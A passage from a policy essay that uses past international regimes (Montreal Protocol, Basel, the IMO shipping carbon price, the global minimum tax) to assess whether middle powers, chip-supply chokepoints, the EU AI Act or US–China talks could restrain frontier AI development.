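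The United States was among the treaty's strongest supporters. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that controls would cost the country about $21 billion over the long run but, even if no other country acted, would bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mainly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. Unlike a state in the ten-state example, the United States would have gained by acting alone, so negotiators didn't have to overcome the usual temptation to free-ride in the country that mattered most. The present American government seems unlikely to make a similar calculation about AI.

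### How did scientists find the illegal CFC-11?

Around 2012, emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, began to rise when they should have been falling. Scientists reported the rise in 2018, and the following year researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the gas to eastern China. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that the region emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, out of a global increase of 11,000 to 17,000 tonnes. Inside Climate News' *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant’s Mysterious Rise to East China* narrows the source to the area around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Factories had probably been making the gas for use in insulating foam, according to NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline*.

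By 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to their 2008–12 average, and Science News attributes about 60% of the fall to eastern China. In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, Park and colleagues (2021) think the world avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, perhaps because scientists reported the problem promptly and industry and the Chinese government responded. They also estimate that the region may hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than it did before 2013, probably from recent production. Much of that gas is presumably in foam and will leak out for decades.

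This is the best example in any of these regimes of outsiders detecting a violation without a spy, a defector or the suspect's permission. Still, the alarm came about six years after the illegal emissions began. Eastern China also didn't account for all the extra gas, and scientists can trace a gas only if they have instruments downwind of it. The University of Bristol reports that the protocol's members decided to widen their monitoring in response.

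Members of the protocol did not have to punish China. The culprits seem to have been companies breaking Chinese law to save money, and the Chinese government had little to lose by closing them down. A government that had secretly ordered a forbidden AI training run would not be so helpful if the run were discovered.

### The Basel Committee

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators from 28 jurisdictions, sets standards for how much capital banks should hold against losses. Its decisions have no legal force, so each jurisdiction has to write them into its own rules. Many countries outside the committee have copied its standards, partly because investors and foreign regulators trust a bank more if its home country applies them.

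In 2017, members agreed on their most recent large package, the last part of the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis. They planned to apply it from 2022. The EU applied most of it in January 2025 but postponed the part on trading risks, first to 2026 and then to 2027. Britain postponed its version to January 2027 to see what the United States would do. American regulators proposed strict rules in 2023, which banks fiercely opposed, and still had no final version at the end of 2025.

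Britain and the EU did not want their banks to hold more capital than American competitors. Both could have gone ahead with higher requirements alone, since a safer banking system benefits the country that has it, but they evidently thought the lost business would outweigh that benefit. A government deciding whether to restrain its AI companies has the same worry about losing business to foreign competitors.

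### A carbon price for ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency that regulates shipping, which produces about 3% of greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025 its members voted 63 to 16, with 24 abstentions, to approve a Net-Zero Framework, according to Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*. IMO (2025) describes the framework as the first in the world to combine mandatory emissions limits and pricing across a whole industry.

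Each ship would have had a strict target and a more lenient one for its emissions per unit of energy used. Its owner would have paid $100 for each tonne of emissions between the two targets and $380 for each tonne above the lenient one. If a ship exceeded the strict target by 1,000 tonnes and the lenient one by 400, its owner would have paid $60,000 for the 600 tonnes between the targets and $152,000 for the other 400, or $212,000 in all. Cleaner ships could have earned credits to sell. The charges would have raised an estimated $11–12 billion a year in 2028–30 to reward cleaner ships and help developing countries.

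The framework would have been hard for the United States to ignore. It would have amended MARPOL, an existing treaty on pollution from ships, whose members must not treat ships from non-parties more favourably than their own. American ships calling at Rotterdam would have had to comply even if their government had rejected the new rules. MARPOL members can also adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority, and it then takes effect automatically unless enough of them object, so neither the United States nor China would have had a veto.

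The United States therefore tried to stop the framework before its formal adoption. In August 2025 four cabinet secretaries called it a global carbon tax in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*. American officials threatened the framework's supporters with visa restrictions on their sailors, extra port fees for their ships and sanctions on their officials. Delegates from one Pacific island nation told Dialogue Earth that senior Americans had also pressured several Pacific governments in their capitals.

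When the members met in London that October to adopt the framework, Saudi Arabia proposed a postponement, which needed only a simple majority. On 17 October the members voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to adjourn for a year. China, India and Kenya, which had voted for the framework in April, supported the delay. Greece and Cyprus, two major shipping nations, abstained.

American threats seem to have turned widespread doubts into a majority for delay, though many delegates attributed the whole reversal to the threats. Delegates from Dominica and Papua New Guinea were also worried that the scheme would raise the price of imported goods and that nobody had settled who would get the money. A research group at University College London (UCL) estimated that transport costs for global trade could rise by about 5% in 2028 and by at least 20% by 2035. China is harder to pressure than a Pacific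 island country and probably had its own reasons.

The extra year didn't help the framework's supporters. In a State Department cable, the United States said it "will not tolerate" a fund that spends carbon revenue on cutting the industry's emissions, according to E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax*. At a meeting in London in the spring of 2026, 55 countries supported the framework and 51 wanted to reopen or weaken it, according to *Progress with Net Zero Framework* by IFSMA, a federation of shipmasters' associations. If those countries had voted accordingly, supporters would have had 52% of the vote, short of the two-thirds they needed.

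The members met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026 but did not hold the special session at which they could have adopted the framework. Instead, they agreed on an outline for a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline starts with a single target, which splits into two at an unspecified later date, and does not set the size of the cuts. It also lets companies comply by investing in projects to reduce shipping emissions, an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Companies could earn a return on these investments, so a shipowner might profit from missing the target.

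IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that a divisive decision would make it harder to agree afterwards on guidelines, verification and certification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). He has a point, because the rules would depend on port officials in countries that had voted against them. But unlike the Wassenaar Arrangement, where supporters of the blocked export controls had no legal way to outvote Russia, the IMO allows a vote. Its head still preferred consensus, which gives the most reluctant large members something close to a veto.

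Governments will resume talks in April 2027 and meet again that October, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026). Even if they agree then, the rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and the first year of compliance would be 2030. WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports that Tuvalu has threatened to go to the International Court of Justice instead. The United States wants a voluntary reward scheme in place of any mandatory price.

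Since 2024, the EU has charged ships for carbon emissions regardless of their flag, including half the emissions from voyages between EU and non-EU ports. The charge is a working example of middle powers applying their rules to outsiders. The EU tried the same with airlines in 2012, but stopped charging for flights to and from other continents after the United States, China and others objected. Governments with a large market can make foreign companies pay for access, but they may back down if the companies' home countries are willing to retaliate.

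### A minimum tax with an American exemption

In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which hosted the talks, wrote model rules for governments to put into their own law, including a penalty for countries that stay out.

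Suppose a company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. That country has the first chance to collect the $10 million needed to bring the company's tax up to 15%. If it declines, the company's home country can collect the money under the "income inclusion rule". If the home country also declines, other countries where the company operates can share it under the "undertaxed profits rule". A tax haven that stays out therefore loses the revenue to other governments without saving the company any tax. Ireland, Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates all introduced their own top-up taxes.

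This is close to the ideal penalty in Nordhaus's model of a climate club, because the states that impose it make money. Detection is also relatively easy, since companies have to file accounts and tax returns. If a well-designed measure against non-parties could overcome a great power's opposition, this one should have had a good chance.

The United States supported the agreement in 2021 but never changed its law to match, as the law firm Fenwick explains. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, he declared that the deal had no force in the United States. Congress then considered an extra tax on investors from countries whose taxes it regarded as unfair. That June, the G7 agreed to exempt companies with American parents from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, and Congress dropped the extra tax.

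The wider group of governments accepted the exemption in a package the OECD announced on 5 January 2026. All 147 members agreed, according to RSM (2026), and the United States was the only country that met the conditions then. The official reason, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026), is that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits heavily enough. That is partly true, but the American tax on foreign profits lets a company average its taxes across countries, so high taxes in Germany can offset very low ones elsewhere.

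The exemption for American companies applies from the start of 2026, according to EY (2026), but they still have to pay a top-up tax in any country that charges its own. The minimum tax has therefore survived in a weaker form. Before the exemption, if a country didn't collect the top-up from American companies, other governments would. Now they can't, so the country has a reason to stop collecting it to attract American investment.

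### What separates the cases?

| Body or rule | Who makes a breach costly? | How can others detect it? | Are there substitutes for what it restricts? | American position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | Banks, to protect themselves | Peer reviews, which judge laws better than practice | Yes; legal banking continues | Supports it and has never been listed | Better laws almost everywhere, applied poorly |
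| Montreal Protocol | Members, by banning trade | Trade data and air samples | Yes, within a few years | Strong support | Nearly all CFC production ended |
| Basel standards | Investors and foreign regulators, weakly | Published accounts and reviews of national rules | Partly; banks can raise capital or lend less | Helped write them but was slow to adopt the latest | Uneven and late |
| Shipping carbon price | Port authorities, if adopted | Fuel and engine records | Yes, but cleaner fuels are much dearer | Opposed it with threats | Postponed twice and weakened |
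| Global minimum tax | Other countries' tax authorities | Accounts and tax returns | Not relevant | Opposed it with threats | In force with an American exemption |

There are only five cases, and the helpful conditions tend to occur together, so nobody can work out precisely how much each condition contributed. For instance, substitutes made the Montreal Protocol cheaper, which also made American support more likely.

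The FATF's record suggests that penalties work best when private companies have their own reasons to impose them. Banks drop clients in listed countries without waiting for diplomats to agree, because fines from American and European regulators have made those clients too expensive to keep. Companies that sell computing power have no such reason to turn away frontier AI developers, who are among their best customers, so a club of states would have to create an incentive.

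Easy detection helped the Montreal Protocol but hasn't been enough elsewhere. Port inspectors could have checked ships' fuel records, and tax officials can read companies' accounts, but the shipping and tax schemes both ran into trouble for other reasons. The FATF has changed laws around the world without being able to measure money laundering. It has been less successful at changing conduct, which a limit on AI would have to do.

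A substitute for CFCs only had to keep food cold. Some uses of frontier AI may also have substitutes, such as a specialised model that can do little besides design drugs. But a company or army that wants a more capable general model than its rivals have will not accept a less capable one. An AI limit would therefore probably be more like the shipping price, where the alternative costs its users much more.

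The clearest difference is American support, or at least tolerance. The United States fought two of the rules, and both had to give way, even though each had majority support at some stage and a credible way of reaching outsiders. American tolerance has often come with an exemption for the United States, in writing for the minimum tax and in practice for the FATF's lists. Both measures are still useful with that exemption, because a tax on European and Asian companies raises money and better banking laws in Pakistan help even if the United States is lax about identifying who owns its companies. A limit on frontier AI that exempted American developers would leave out most of the companies it was meant to restrain.

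## What leverage would a club without the United States and China have?

American and Chinese developers depend on machines, factories and customers in other countries. Some stages of the chip supply chain are chokepoints, controlled by so few firms or states that those in control can cut off others. A club of middle powers could therefore withhold things that both the United States and China want. But the states with the strongest chokepoints also tend to rely most on American protection.

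### Machines, chips and memory

If the Netherlands refused to export ASML's lithography machines, AI developers would not feel the effect for years, because the machines already in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would keep working. ASML could speed up the effect by withholding spare parts and engineers, but that would cripple factories in Taiwan and South Korea, which the club would want on its side.

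The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its most advanced lithography machines to China, partly because the United States pressed it not to. Yet the best Chinese models trail American ones by only months. Chinese companies also bought, rented and smuggled chips made elsewhere, which makes the effect of the restriction hard to isolate. Still, the case suggests that withholding the machines slows a determined country but doesn't stop it.

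A ban on selling finished chips would take effect sooner. If Taiwan stopped TSMC from supplying American developers, deliveries would stop within months, and TSMC's factory in Arizona could replace only some of them. But the ban wouldn't affect chips already installed, most of which are in the United States. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's every 145 days until the chips wore out. If a developer's computing power would otherwise have doubled every year, two years of embargo would leave it with a quarter of what it had planned. That would be a serious setback, but the developer would still have as much computing power as it started with.

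A club that included South Korea and Japan could also have some leverage over memory and materials. Two of the three firms that make memory for AI chips are South Korean, but the third, Micron, is American. Japanese firms dominate several of the chemicals that chip factories need, and a factory that lost them would have to stop once its stocks ran out. Japan tightened its export controls on three such chemicals in 2019 during a dispute with South Korea. South Korean factories kept running, and their government paid local firms to develop substitutes, so using this kind of leverage can weaken it.

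The United States claims authority over much of this trade. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that its foreign direct product rules can cover an item with no American content if someone made it using American technology, software or equipment. In December 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added two such rules for chipmaking equipment, in BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). They cover foreign machines that contain even one American chip, and BIS tells exporters to presume that every machine does. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, the rules therefore touch virtually every chipmaking machine in the world. (The broader ban on sales to China exempts exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which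 have controls of their own.)

Although these rules can stop a South Korean company from selling to a Chinese one, they can't force it to sell to an American one. The United States would have to respond to an embargo with pressure, and it could apply plenty. ASML gets the light sources for its best machines from a subsidiary in California, and chip designers everywhere rely on American software. If the Netherlands cut off American chip factories, the United States could cut off ASML.

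### Data centres and the American chip rule of November 2026

Countries that host data centres could refuse to rent computing power to developers who break the club's rules. This would work immediately but would hardly affect American developers, who have most of their chips at home. Chinese developers have more to lose. They cannot lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, so many of them rented these chips abroad, and data centres opened in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand to serve them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

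The United States moved to close that route in mid-November with a new rule, which took effect on 19 November. In its announcement, BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions on advanced AI chips. The announcement also says, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

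Exporters now need an American licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed. Sites that pool their computing power count as one. The rule also covers chips already abroad, so a data centre in Kuala Lumpur that takes on a large Chinese customer next year will need American permission. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

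The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would take 39 days to reach the training compute cap in MIRI's draft treaty and about 53 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4. The United States has thus applied a threshold to its rivals that is almost as strict as the one MIRI proposes for everyone.

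Exporters must obtain records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide them, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models on a Chinese company's behalf. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops.

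A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government thinks chips are likely to be diverted to China. Holland & Knight reports a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. The government can add more countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). In the five named countries, companies with American headquarters are exempt if exporters report each month what they shipped, how powerful it was and who will use it. The Vanguard USA reports that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

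This takes away half of what a host country could bring to a club, which needs to be able to offer benefits as well as withhold them. Malaysia can still refuse to rent chips to a Chinese developer, but it can no longer promise large amounts of computing power to one that accepts the club's rules, because the United States might refuse the licence.

The rule also requires factories to get a licence to supply certain advanced chips, whatever the destination, if the designer lacks American approval or authorisation. Holland & Knight notes that designers based in Israel, a close American ally, cannot get the general authorisation and must seek approval individually. So the United States already helps decide whose chips TSMC may make.

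A court might narrow the rule. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its export regulations, and it had supported a bill to give it more authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But a cloud company that depends on Nvidia would take a big risk by ignoring the rule before a court had narrowed it.

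### Which assets reach the leaders?

A club could also deny developers access to its markets, which would cut their revenue at once. But they could still train models for their own governments or for customers at home. Researchers are even harder to control. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain could regulate what it trains there, but Google could move the work, and Britain could hardly forbid the researchers to leave.

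| Asset | Main holders outside the US and China | How fast denial would bite | Likely American response | Whom it could limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Netherlands, with German optics | Years; sooner if ASML withdrew servicing | Withhold components; tariffs | Both leaders, slowly |
| Chip fabrication | Taiwan, South Korea | Months, for new chips only | Withhold software and machines; reduce military support | Both leaders' growth, especially America's |
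| Memory | South Korea | Months | Reserve Micron's output; tariffs | Both leaders' growth, in part |
| Chip materials | Japan | Weeks to months, as stocks run out | Pressure on Japan; pay for substitutes | Both leaders, but Taiwan and South Korea first |
| Market access | EU, Japan, India, Britain | At once, for sales | Tariffs and visa bans | What the leaders sell, not what they train |
| Data-centre hosting | Malaysia, Singapore, the Gulf states and others | At once, for rented chips | Refuse export licences | Members and Chinese renters |
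| Talent | Britain, Canada, France, India and others | Years | Offer visas and high salaries | Mostly members |

A club could restrict what American developers train in their own data centres only by using its members' assets in the chip supply chain. A handful of states hold those assets, and without Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, the club's leverage would be limited to its customers, hosting and talent. It could still impose a cap on its own members, but hardly any of them have a developer that the cap would affect.

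### The middle-power treaty

One proposal would have middle powers use all their leverage to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, attributes it to two AI-safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI. The proposal leaves inspection to a separate framework, such as the one Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI, and concentrates on how to make reluctant states accept it.

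The proposal starts from the position of a country that cannot win the race to superintelligence or persuade the leaders to stop. Such a country may make a "Vassal's Wager" by allying itself with a superpower and hoping to keep its sovereignty afterwards. The bet fails if the superpower builds an AI it can't control, or if it wins the race and no longer needs allies. The proposal concludes that most middle powers would do better to work together to prevent superintelligence.

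The treaty would take effect once its signatories represented at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, a government could sign without antagonising a superpower or paying for sanctions too weak to work. After that, members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. These restrictions would make membership more attractive as the club grew.

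Members would also agree in advance on red lines for dangerous AI research and the penalty for crossing each one, so an outsider would know what to expect. The penalties would escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty together, so an outsider would have to spread any retaliation across the whole coalition.

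In extreme cases, the treaty would treat dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so that members could claim a right to use force in self-defence before anyone attacked them. The proposal justifies this by arguing that, although two nuclear powers can deter each other indefinitely, a country that automated every important part of AI research would have a lead that could only grow, until no other country could resist it. This is a forecast, and the case for economic isolation, let alone force, is much weaker if rivals can catch up.

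The trigger is a sensible answer to the problem of critical mass, but 20% looks low. In the ten-state example, with a penalty of 1 per member, critical mass was eight states, whereas a 20% trigger would require only two. With two members, each would have to impose a penalty of 3.5 to make joining as attractive as staying out for an ordinary state, and a penalty of 11 to do the same for the frontier state.

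The trigger is also based on the wrong measures. The Montreal Protocol took effect once countries with enough of the world's CFC consumption had joined, whereas this treaty could take effect without Taiwan, South Korea or Japan. On rough current figures, India and the EU could just about meet both conditions by themselves. The 20 countries that signed the September call for control have around 15% of world output but only about 6% of world population. A rich-country club without India would need several populous developing countries, and Indonesia, Brazil and Pakistan have already joined China's organisation.

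### Would the treaty survive contact with a superpower?

Even if members agree to act in unison, a superpower can punish them individually. Before the vote on the shipping carbon price, the United States put pressure on individual governments, and the majority disappeared. China did something similar in 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. China blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in China, European carmakers began to run short of cheap chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. Both cases involved far less isolation than this treaty threatens.

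Taiwan would be the most valuable member and probably the least willing to join. It relies on American weapons, and perhaps on American forces, to deter a Chinese invasion, so joining an embargo on the United States would endanger its survival. Most states also do not recognise Taiwan, so it could not sign the treaty in the usual way. Japan and South Korea host American troops, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO. The possibility of losing American protection could influence all of these governments even if the United States never threatened to withdraw it.

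Members would also bear very unequal burdens. The Netherlands would lose sales of lithography machines, and TSMC, which gets most of its revenue from North American customers, would lose most of its business. A state that neither makes chips nor builds models would give up far less and get the same safety. The club could compensate the exporters from a common fund, as the Montreal Protocol compensated developing countries, but the payments would be enormous and continue for years.

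International law is another obstacle to using force. The UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also strike first when an attack is truly imminent, but training a model falls short of that. Middle powers could agree by treaty that AI research counts as an attack, but the treaty wouldn't bind states that hadn't joined it. The United States and China also have nuclear weapons, so a threat to bomb their data centres would be either not credible or extremely dangerous.

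MIRI's draft treaty contains a similar provision, which MIRI's *Summary* describes as acknowledging a right to narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail. But under the draft, the United States and China would lead the coalition, so the targets would be weaker states. MIRI also argues that a partial coalition could hold back everyone else if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This is plausible if the coalition includes the United States. A club without the United States would have the factories, at best, but few of the leading chip designers or cloud companies.

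Leicht, who writes about AI policy, calls the middle-power proposal admirably honest because it spells out what it would take to force the United States to stop, including threats to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. He thinks no American government would let another country dictate its AI policy, because control over AI is too valuable strategically and refusing foreign demands is too easy a way to win votes.

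Timing may be the proposal's most serious problem. Its supporters concede that even complete isolation might not deter a superpower that believed superintelligence was within reach, so they want middle powers to act early. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the earlier work behind the proposal, also argues that as the superpowers' companies automate their economies, the superpowers will need other countries less and middle powers will lose diplomatic leverage. The treaty would work best early, but few governments will accept a trade war over a danger that hasn't yet appeared.

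### Certifying states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a milder design. An international organisation would set minimum standards for regulating AI and certify countries that met them, while each government would certify companies and inspect individual models at home. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting chips and other inputs to those countries. A country might have to adopt both restrictions to keep its certificate, so each new member would add to the pressure on those outside.

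The design borrows from the bodies that oversee aviation and shipping and from the Financial Action Task Force. Governments would find it easier to accept than foreign inspectors, because a developer's secrets would stay with its own regulator. Members could start with modest standards, such as testing before release, and tighten them later.

The main drawback, which has also troubled the task force, is that reviewers can check laws much more easily than enforcement. If the United States failed to qualify, the import ban would also be very broad, because American companies use AI to write software, design products and answer customers. Members would have to ban a large share of American exports or find a way to prove which goods were free of AI. They would be tempted to certify the United States on generous terms, much as governments exempted American companies from the minimum tax. The proposal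 also covers only civilian AI, as its title indicates, so it would not limit what an army could train.

A club could avoid most of these difficulties by applying its conditions to AI models, roughly as the EU does, instead of to every product made with them.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a working system of conditional market access for frontier AI. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ operations to train and Kimi K2 Thinking took fewer, although Kimi is far more capable. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic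 risk if it is capable enough.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

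Excluding a company from the EU market is a more powerful threat than fining it. A company with worldwide sales of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion. If it made a fifth of those sales in the EU, exclusion would cost it €10 billion in sales a year.

The AI Act is legally binding, officials can check compliance, and a breach can be expensive, so it comes closer to passing the four tests than any international arrangement on AI. But it sets no compute cap, and although the Commission can keep a dangerous model off the European market, that doesn't stop anyone from training it or releasing it elsewhere. A developer has no duties under the Act for a model it never offers in the EU, and military and national-security uses are exempt. The Act therefore limits only deployment within the EU, though it might still change a model sold elsewhere if a company found it cheaper to build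 one version for everyone.

By early December 2026, the Commission had held its new powers for only four months, too little time to judge whether it will use the strongest of them against an American company. Its record under other digital laws suggests that it will be slow and that the United States will object. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 under its law on online platforms, two years after opening proceedings. Later that month, the US government imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law. A commissioner considering whether to withdraw the most popular American model from the market will have in mind that ban and the millions of Europeans who use the model at work.

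### Did international AI governance die early?

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argues that meaningful agreements are nearly impossible before advanced AI arrives. He thinks the important governments don't want such agreements, while many researchers treat the matter as a coordination problem that a clever enough design could solve.

The United States, he says, needs little from other countries on AI, because its own laws could change how American companies build and release models. It also has no regulatory standard it wants to export. China could start a process of its own, but Washington would suspect any country that followed, and that country might lose access to American chips and models. Both powers would have to reveal closely guarded information for verification to work. Middle powers care less and know less about AI than the two governments they want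 to restrain, and the United States and China may see any proposal from them as an attempt to catch up.

Leicht also stresses that governments disagree about how important AI is and keep changing their minds. The EU AI Act began as a technical law about consumer products. Once AI became politically important, ministers who had not been part of the early compromises saw little reason to honour them, and the law nearly failed. A treaty would take years to negotiate, so the same could happen to it several times.

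His evidence that governments aren't paying attention is less convincing. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided the world into tiers with different access to American chips, and he says other countries would have fought hard over their places if they had understood the stakes. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Trump administration abandoned the rule amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The November rule formally repealed it. The September call for control also shows that some middle powers now take frontier AI seriously.

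The argument about incentives has held up much better. Trump has since rejected international control outright, and the November rule allows the United States to punish countries that merely tolerate evasion. Leicht goes too far in saying that middle powers have no leverage, since frontier AI depends on ASML's lithography machines and TSMC's chips. But this leverage matters little if governments are afraid to use it, and so far no middle power has used a chokepoint to restrain American AI.

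Leicht recommends preparing narrow measures that leaders can adopt quickly when an event forces them to act. Meanwhile, a country could require domestic tests or pass the certification laws that Trager and colleagues describe, without waiting for a grand treaty.

### Building a frontier model together

Some people propose that middle powers pool their money and talent to build frontier AI themselves. They could obtain enough computing power for a single model. The EU has announced €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's. Members would then have a model that no foreign government could switch off, and experts who understood the technology well enough to inspect models built by others.

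Keeping up would be much harder. A joint project would have to match a large part of American private investment in AI every year and settle its members' disputes over where to put the data centres. It would probably also run on American-designed chips, so the United States could slow it by withholding export licences.

Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers against developing their own frontier AI because they would struggle to catch up with the United States. It suggests they invest in industries that advanced AI will need, including semiconductors, robots, factories and batteries, and that those with nuclear weapons preserve their ability to retaliate after an attack. Chatham House similarly recommends that countries with suitable industries specialise in one part of the AI supply chain until others can't do without them.

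A joint model would also do nothing to limit AI, at least at first. In the earlier example of ten frontier projects, each with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, adding an eleventh would raise the combined risk from about 40% to 43%. Middle powers might reply that their project would be more careful than the others, or that with a frontier developer of their own, they could finally offer restraint in exchange for American or Chinese restraint. The second reply has some merit, but they would have to be willing to stop a project on which they had just spent tens of billions.

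Specialising is cheaper and adds no new competitor. But a country becomes indispensable by supplying everyone reliably, and its customers will start looking for alternatives as soon as it threatens to stop.

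## Could a US–China agreement or a crisis supply the missing leadership?

Middle powers would need far less leverage if the United States and China agreed to restrain their own developers. The two governments talked about AI for much of 2026, and by November President Trump was promising "joint guardrails" with Xi Jinping. A bad enough accident might also change what both governments want. But neither the talks nor the year's accidents have yet forced either government to give up much.

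### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings, a Washington think tank, calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. That November, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

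*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that officials began discussing a new channel in the spring of 2026 because Anthropic's powerful new model, Mythos, had alarmed both the US and Chinese governments. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that May to start a dialogue between their governments, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

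Xi then visited Washington in September. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two governments nevertheless established a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements, which match closely except that the Americans call the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese call it the AI Dialogue.

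The incident channel was still not working in mid-November. Senior officials mostly contacted each other directly, according to *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), a report by the US state broadcaster VOA that draws on Reuters. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

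Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". No written statement released after the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry, in its account, said the two countries should keep AI under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems. The 2024 understanding covered only nuclear weapons but is better documented, because both governments included it in their official accounts, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

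It is also unclear what counts as human involvement, including whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack (Centrum.cz). An officer who approves a list of 500 targets in one minute is involved but decides very little. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It restricts how armies use AI but not how capable the AI can be, so either country could comply while training models of any size.

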